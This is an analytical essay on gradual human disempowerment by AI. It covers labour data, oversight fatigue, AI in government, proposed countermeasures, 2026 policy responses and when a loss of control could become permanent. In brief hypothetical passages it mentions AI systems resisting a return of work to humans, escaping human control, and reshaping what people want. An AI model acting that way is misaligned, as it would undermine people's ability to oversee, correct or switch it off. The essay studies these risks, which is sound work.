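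The labour share can also fall without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. If a firm pays its staff $55 out of every $100 it earns, and then earns $5 more and keeps it all as profit, the staff's share drops to about 52 per cent. Something like this seems to be happening in the United States. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent, hourly pay after inflation rose by only 0.7 per cent, and total hours worked rose slightly. Workers are earning a little more per hour but getting a smaller share of what they produce. If this is disempowerment at all, it fits relative disempowerment better than absolute.

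The clearest sign of replacement is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assists people, and they remained after excluding technology firms and jobs that can be done from home. Pay changed much less than employment.

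Unemployment figures, by contrast, show no jump among recent college graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government survey and also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

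Both findings could be right. A 23-year-old who can't get a programming job and takes one in a café is missing from the payroll figures for programmers but never counts as unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring. Employers can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone. Anthropic has found tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), while overall unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, though he wanted the country to prepare for serious disruption.

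### From doing the work to checking it

Employment figures don't measure what people decide at work. The best source on that is a study of more than 20 companies by a working group at MIT, which Armstrong and Shah (2026) report in *Humans in the Loop*. The companies were in healthcare, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025 the group interviewed executives who were introducing generative AI, managers who oversaw it and employees who used it.

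At companies that used these tools, employees moved from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer-service staff, for example, stopped talking to customers and began watching over a bot that did. Armstrong and Shah compare this shift to that of machinists, who once guided a mill by hand and now oversee one that follows a program.

News reports have described these as supervisory roles, which makes them sound like promotions. Some may be good jobs, since operators in nuclear power stations are supervisors in this sense and have interesting, well-paid work. But people who mind automated machines in factories are supervisors too, often for lower wages, and some of the new jobs consist of tediously reviewing what AI has written. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that workers need.

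The researchers did find that people still had a good deal of choice. Companies used the same technology in very different ways, employees could often shape how it affected their day, and the most mature projects usually relied on advice from experts who knew the work. This is evidence against the idea that competition already determines how firms use AI. However, the companies volunteered to take part, and Google helped pay for the research. The interviews also ended in 2025, before agents could reliably finish a day's work on their own.

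Whether a supervisor is really in control depends on how much time and knowledge they have. Suppose an employee must approve 200 actions by an AI agent in an eight-hour day, which gives her almost two and a half minutes for each. If the agent gets faster and sends 2,000, she has 14 seconds. She still has the formal power to refuse, but she can't check each action as carefully. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi raised this worry in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). They argue that constant requests for approval may make people pay less attention, and that long reliance on automation may weaken the skills needed to supervise it.

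The hiring figures are more worrying than their size suggests. Senior staff can check an AI's legal research because they spent years doing that research themselves. If firms stop hiring juniors, it is unclear where the next generation of supervisors will come from.

### Advice and friendship

Some of Claude's users treat it as a friend or a romantic partner. About 1 conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment, according to Anthropic's summary. Sharma and colleagues also found that in about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on the assistant, the user had no other support or had rejected it. Most of the other users still had some human support and used AI to fill the gaps.

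People who ask an AI for advice may still ignore it and decide for themselves. Experiments give some reason to think that the advice influences people. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Luettgau and others, in which people tended to follow an AI's advice about their personal lives but got no lasting benefit. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which the opinions people expressed in writing shifted when they had help from an opinionated language model.

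That second experiment is better evidence about culture than a count of AI-written web pages would be, because pages that nobody reads have no influence, while a model that helps millions of people phrase their opinions could have a lot. If everyone's model leaned the same way, public opinion might shift without anyone noticing the source.

### Who can overrule AI in government?

British MPs already appear to use chatbots to write speeches, according to a statistical analysis of the parliamentary record cited by Sharma and colleagues. An MP can cross out any line before delivering it, and other MPs can vote the other way, so the delegation can still be reversed. But as with the public comment about the forest, a busy MP may read out a view that isn't quite their own.

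In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The council could have amended or rejected the text, and it could still repeal it. But the other councillors did not know that a machine had drafted it, and they might have read it more carefully if they had.

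In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, software made the decision itself, using simple arithmetic rather than AI in the modern sense. From 2016 the welfare system compared people's benefits with their annual income, spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose their job and claim benefits. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when they had no work, and bill them for benefits they had been entitled to.

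Many people had the power to overrule Australia's Robodebt scheme. Tribunals cancelled individual debts, but the government continued the scheme until late 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated by the scheme was unlawful. It promised refunds the next year. By then it had wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people. People kept the ability to reverse the decision, but doing so took more than three years, even though the system was crude and anyone could check its error with a calculator. The delay was due more to officials who wanted to keep the scheme than to the software.

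### What nobody counts

Current evidence suggests that people are delegating a lot of work and some personal judgement to AI, but there is little sign that humans have lost control of institutions. Total employment has hardly changed, and the indicators that have changed mostly concern money and entry-level jobs. Labour's share of income was falling long before chatbots, and economists still disagree about AI's effect on young workers.

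Statisticians built these indicators for other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues proposed some that would measure influence more directly, including AI's role in major corporate decisions and its use in making policy and law. There are no regular official figures for either. EconoTimes points out that Kulveit and colleagues also did not settle what level should cause alarm.

A count of how often people overrule the AI systems they supervise would be hard to interpret. If a bank's loan officers accept 98 per cent of an AI's recommendations, the AI may be very good or the officers may have stopped reading them. The bank could find out by adding some deliberately bad recommendations and seeing how many the officers catch, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons. It could also switch the system off for a day to see whether the officers can still decide on loans without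 it.

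## Could people notice the process and stop it?

A slow loss of influence should be easier to stop than a sudden one, because people can watch it happen and change course. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if an AI system or a group of plotters seizes power, people may notice too late, and a strong opponent will resist whatever they try. A gradual process would give them time to learn how it works, and they could use capable AI to respond. Davidson therefore suggests that most work on the problem can wait. He adds that everyone would have a very strong reason to prevent the process if they all stood to lose everything.

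His argument depends on people still being able to act once they understand the problem. If their bargaining power shrinks every year, they will understand more by waiting but be less able to change the outcome.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives another reason to doubt that people would lose influence quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes things worse, in which people lose their jobs and so have less influence, and governments then neglect them further. He thinks a realistic account would also include feedback in the other direction, in which job losses make people angry, angry people organise, and governments restrict the technology.

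Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. He expects today's displaced workers to be better at organising, since many are highly skilled professionals. Public opinion could depend more on beliefs than on facts. Sackings caused by a company's own bad decisions may still strengthen a movement against AI if people blame AI for them.

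Some people would also defend AI, including those whose jobs depend on the industry and those who have grown attached to their AI companions. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. He therefore expects open conflict between supporters and opponents, with different results in places such as the European Union, which has strong protections for workers, and China, where the state tightly controls both AI and public debate.

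He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. With AI, expecting to lose control might instead help prevent the loss, because people may act in time to keep control.

Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios contain little about organised opposition. Kulveit and colleagues did consider protest, but they expected automated police and surveillance to make it futile. Jedlička's own examples partly support that view. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had more leverage because the studios needed scripts. A studio that could make films without writers could have ignored the strike. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while institutions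 still need the people resisting. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt began.

### Why people might fail to act

One obstacle is that experts in each field may assume another field will supply the solution, as Jan Kulveit argues in his essay *Shell Games and Flinches*. An economist, for example, might say that the state will tax AI and share out the money. A political scientist might trust voters to make the state do so, and leave it to experts on culture to explain how voters will form their own opinions when AI writes most of what they read. Each answer sounds reasonable but leaves the hard part to another field.

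Governments may also be too busy to notice or stop the process. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI systems built to win attention will keep officials occupied with visible crises. A ministry might have ten analysts who study slow-moving problems. When a flood comes, the minister moves eight of them to emergency work, and the other two, constantly interrupted, leave for quieter jobs. When the next slow problem arrives, nobody in the ministry can recognise it, so the minister relies on an AI system's advice and has even less reason to hire analysts.

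Sahoo turns this into a simple model. Let *C* be people's capacity to challenge AI decisions, and *D* the share of decisions they have handed over. Each year,

new *C* = old *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09),

where the 0.09 applies only if the capacity goes unused. With every decision handed over and no practice, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. In Sahoo's simulations it reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 40 to 50 if skills fade more slowly.

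The simulations can't show that recovery is impossible, because the equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can never rise. The model is a clear example of the one-way feedback that Jedlička criticises. Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. He reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. But he also describes those sums as about 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending, which runs to trillions of dollars. His account of how an office loses its experts is more persuasive than his estimate of how long it takes.

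A deeper worry is that people might stop wanting to object. Sahoo (2026) points out in *Memetic Capture* that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but that culture shapes what they want. Someone who has confided in an AI since childhood may not feel that anything is missing. If AI changes what people want, they may think they have changed their own minds and see nothing to resist.

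Davidson is more hopeful about culture. He expects people whom AI exploits to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. One reader of his notes added that the French court read Voltaire, although he attacked its privileges, because no writer on its own side was as witty. On this argument, AI could supply wit cheaply to every side, so groups defending human interests might still compete even if they paid for only 1 per cent of what AI produced.

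That works only if people still prefer the side that defends them, and Sahoo doubts that they will. His theory is hard to test because people captured by AI would give the same survey answers as people who were simply happy with it. It would help to know whether people still endorsed their new tastes after some months away from the AI.

### Countermeasures and competition

Even if enough people notice and want to act, most of the measures they could take have drawbacks for those who adopt them, and a country or company that refuses to adopt them may gain on those that do.

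**Measuring human influence** is the cheapest. *Memetic Capture* proposes an index for culture, a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans
- the share of decisions about what to show people that humans make
- the share of social time that people spend with each other and not with AI
- the variety of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture

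If the scores are 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 and count equally, the index is 0.6. Suppose AI then takes over every decision about what people see, while AI-made culture becomes as varied as human-made culture. The second score drops to 0 and the fourth rises to 1, so the index stays at 0.6.

Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any single score falls by more than a set amount within a year. But if the limit were five points, a score could fall by four points every year and lose 20 points in five years without triggering a review. To catch such gradual declines, regulators would also need to compare each score with its value in a fixed starting year.

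AI companies would bear most of the cost, because they would have to report the figures. A country that measured alone would lose little and still get useful figures. But the figures wouldn't restrain anyone until a government acted on them.

**Requiring human decisions** has greater drawbacks. In his paper on policy myopia, Sahoo wants people to deliberate on some important public choices even where AI would decide more efficiently, because people lose skills they don't use. Organisations would take longer to decide and spend more on wages, and the public would get worse decisions wherever the AI's judgement was better.

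When only some countries require people to make decisions, the rule is easiest to keep where the work can't move abroad, as in courts and schools. It is hardest to keep in finance and war. Nobody can take a local murder trial to a faster court in another country. But if a bank employee must spend an hour on every loan, customers may borrow from a foreign bank that answers in seconds, unless the government stops them. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

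Organisations can also obey the letter of the rule by having someone approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Sahoo describes a related danger he calls "legitimacy laundering", in which an official complaints channel can make people more willing to accept AI decisions, even if complaints almost never succeed.

**Taxing AI use** would raise money for people who lose their wages. *Position*, a 2026 paper, proposes that AI providers pay a percentage of their revenue from tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, so providers couldn't avoid it by moving data centres abroad, and countries without their own AI companies would get a share.

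Companies could under-report their tokens, so the cloud firms that run the models would check the count. If the cloud firms couldn't check it, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Only the inspections would work at present, because the other two methods have unsolved technical problems. A company that ran a freely available model on its own machines could escape all three measures unless governments kept track of advanced chips.

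The tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers. If AI did a $60,000 job for $6,000 in tokens, a 10 per cent tax would raise the price to $6,600. The tax would have to be 900 per cent for the AI to cost as much as the worker. The proposal also exempts sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that bought AI to replace its claims staff would presumably pay no tax, and neither would the automated firms in Critch's production web, which trade mostly with each other.

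Providers would probably pass much of the cost on to their customers, and people on tight budgets might have to give up using AI. Some AI companies might move to countries that didn't join. The United States could also retaliate, as it did by threatening tariffs over European taxes on digital services. *Position* recommends a coalition, such as the European Union, whose market is too large for companies to abandon.

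Davidson suggests that the state could instead use a tax on AI to give everyone some capital, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. The owners of AI would pay for this, and the state would still have to protect people's capital.

**AI delegates** are assistants that would follow politics or negotiate on a person's behalf. Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI that actively represented their political interests could fix many oversight problems. A tenant's delegate could read a 900-page housing bill overnight and warn her about the clause that affects her.

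Competition would help this measure spread, because anyone with a delegate would have an advantage over anyone without. For the same reason, it would be unfair to leave people to buy their own. *Position* cites work on "agentic inequality", the gap between people with many excellent agents and people with a few poor ones. A tenant with one mediocre delegate might be no better off than before if her landlord had a thousand excellent ones. A government could provide good delegates for everyone, but people would be trusting the state to supply the tool they used to watch it. Delegates also leave people with less practice at politics, and a delegate that explains the world to its owner can influence what she asks for.

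**Agreements between states** would deal with the competition itself. Without an agreement, a country whose rules slow its growth falls further behind its rivals every year, like Bostrom's hobbyists. Its generals may find this unacceptable even if its citizens are willing to accept slower growth to keep control.

*Memetic Capture* suggests rewarding members by letting any AI product that meets one member's standards be sold in all the others. That gives companies and countries a reason to join, but it wouldn't influence a government that was automating its own army, since it wouldn't be selling the result.

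Davidson generally expects leaders to be able to agree, but in arguing the other side he gave several reasons they might fail. Countries with old grievances sometimes refuse deals that would benefit both. Leaders who expected to live comfortably whatever happened would have little selfish reason to agree. And a promise that neither side could break might require both to hand their armed forces over to AI, which would undermine the aim of keeping humans in control.

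### What governments did in 2026

Politicians began to respond in the autumn of 2026, though mostly to a different danger. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would cover any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

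The second part of that definition would not cover gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system needs to plan anything. The first part could prevent much of it, since replacing people nearly everywhere requires AI that can do nearly everything. But firms might still replace people one occupation at a time with narrower systems. The bill also couldn't bind other countries, and would only commit the United States to seeking agreements, working with allies and using export controls.

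Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had support from several employees of leading AI companies but was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, even calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

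The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). They promised to provide ways to shut systems down, allow outside testing "where appropriate", and share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

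Even if everyone kept these promises, they would do little about gradual disempowerment. The text, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the "widespread adoption" of AI among its aims. Its signatories want to make AI safe enough to use everywhere, but the argument for gradual disempowerment is that such widespread use could disempower people even if the AI is safe and obedient.

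On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His call had the widest reach of the three because it was addressed to every country, but it did not oblige any of them to act. A framework would bind only the states that agreed to it.

These events count against the idea that society will simply look on. Politicians and AI workers were trying to stop something that hadn't happened yet, much as Jedlička predicted, and immediate crises had not taken up all their attention. But a superintelligence that escapes human control is an easy danger to picture. When Sanders explained the bill, he spoke of a system that "could act independently of human control". None of the three initiatives was aimed at companies and ministries that replace their staff with AI that follows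 instructions, and by early December none had legally restricted anyone.

### When would the loss be permanent?

People have often lost influence and won it back, so the argument needs a reason why they couldn't this time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that such a claim requires people to have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough, and neither is a long period without control, since people who hadn't recovered their influence by 2100 might still do so later.

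Meaningful influence, in this sense, means being able to use suitable institutions to change important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works. People can have it without supervising everything that machines do.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate two routes to a permanent loss. The total probability is

*P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(permanent loss without a catastrophe),

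where *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after a catastrophe. They give no figures, but the formula shows why preparing for disasters is not enough. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and *Q* is 0.9. The first term is then 1 per cent, and better emergency planning could bring it close to zero. The second term, which includes gradual disempowerment, might not change at all.

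The obvious remedy is to switch the machines off. To do that, people have to notice the problem, find all the systems involved, have the authority to stop them, and keep essential services running in the meantime. Dependence on AI makes the last of these the hardest. A parliament that handed its country's tax office to AI could change its mind in the first year and rehire the staff. After 30 years, the staff would have retired and nobody else would understand the records. Parliament would still have the legal power to switch the system off, but no sensible member would vote for it because pensions would go unpaid the next month.

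That loss still isn't permanent. The country could train new officials over ten years while the AI kept working, then transfer the work gradually. Dependence alone makes recovery slow and expensive. Recovery would become impossible only if something kept blocking the transfer: AI systems that resisted it, a small group that benefited from the arrangement and controlled automated police, rivals so far ahead that no government dared to slow down, or a public that no longer wanted the power back. Each of these needs its own evidence, and the first two are the older worries about power-seeking AI and human tyranny.

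Differences between countries make it even harder to show that a loss of human control would be permanent. If even one large country kept people in charge and prospered, it could show others how to do the same and perhaps help them. The loss would be complete only if that country also lost out to its competitors.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping independent backup systems, people who still know how to do the work, and tested plans for a handover. The tax office could keep a few dozen trained officials to process one region's returns by hand every year. This would cost a little money, and a finance minister looking for savings would be tempted to cut it.
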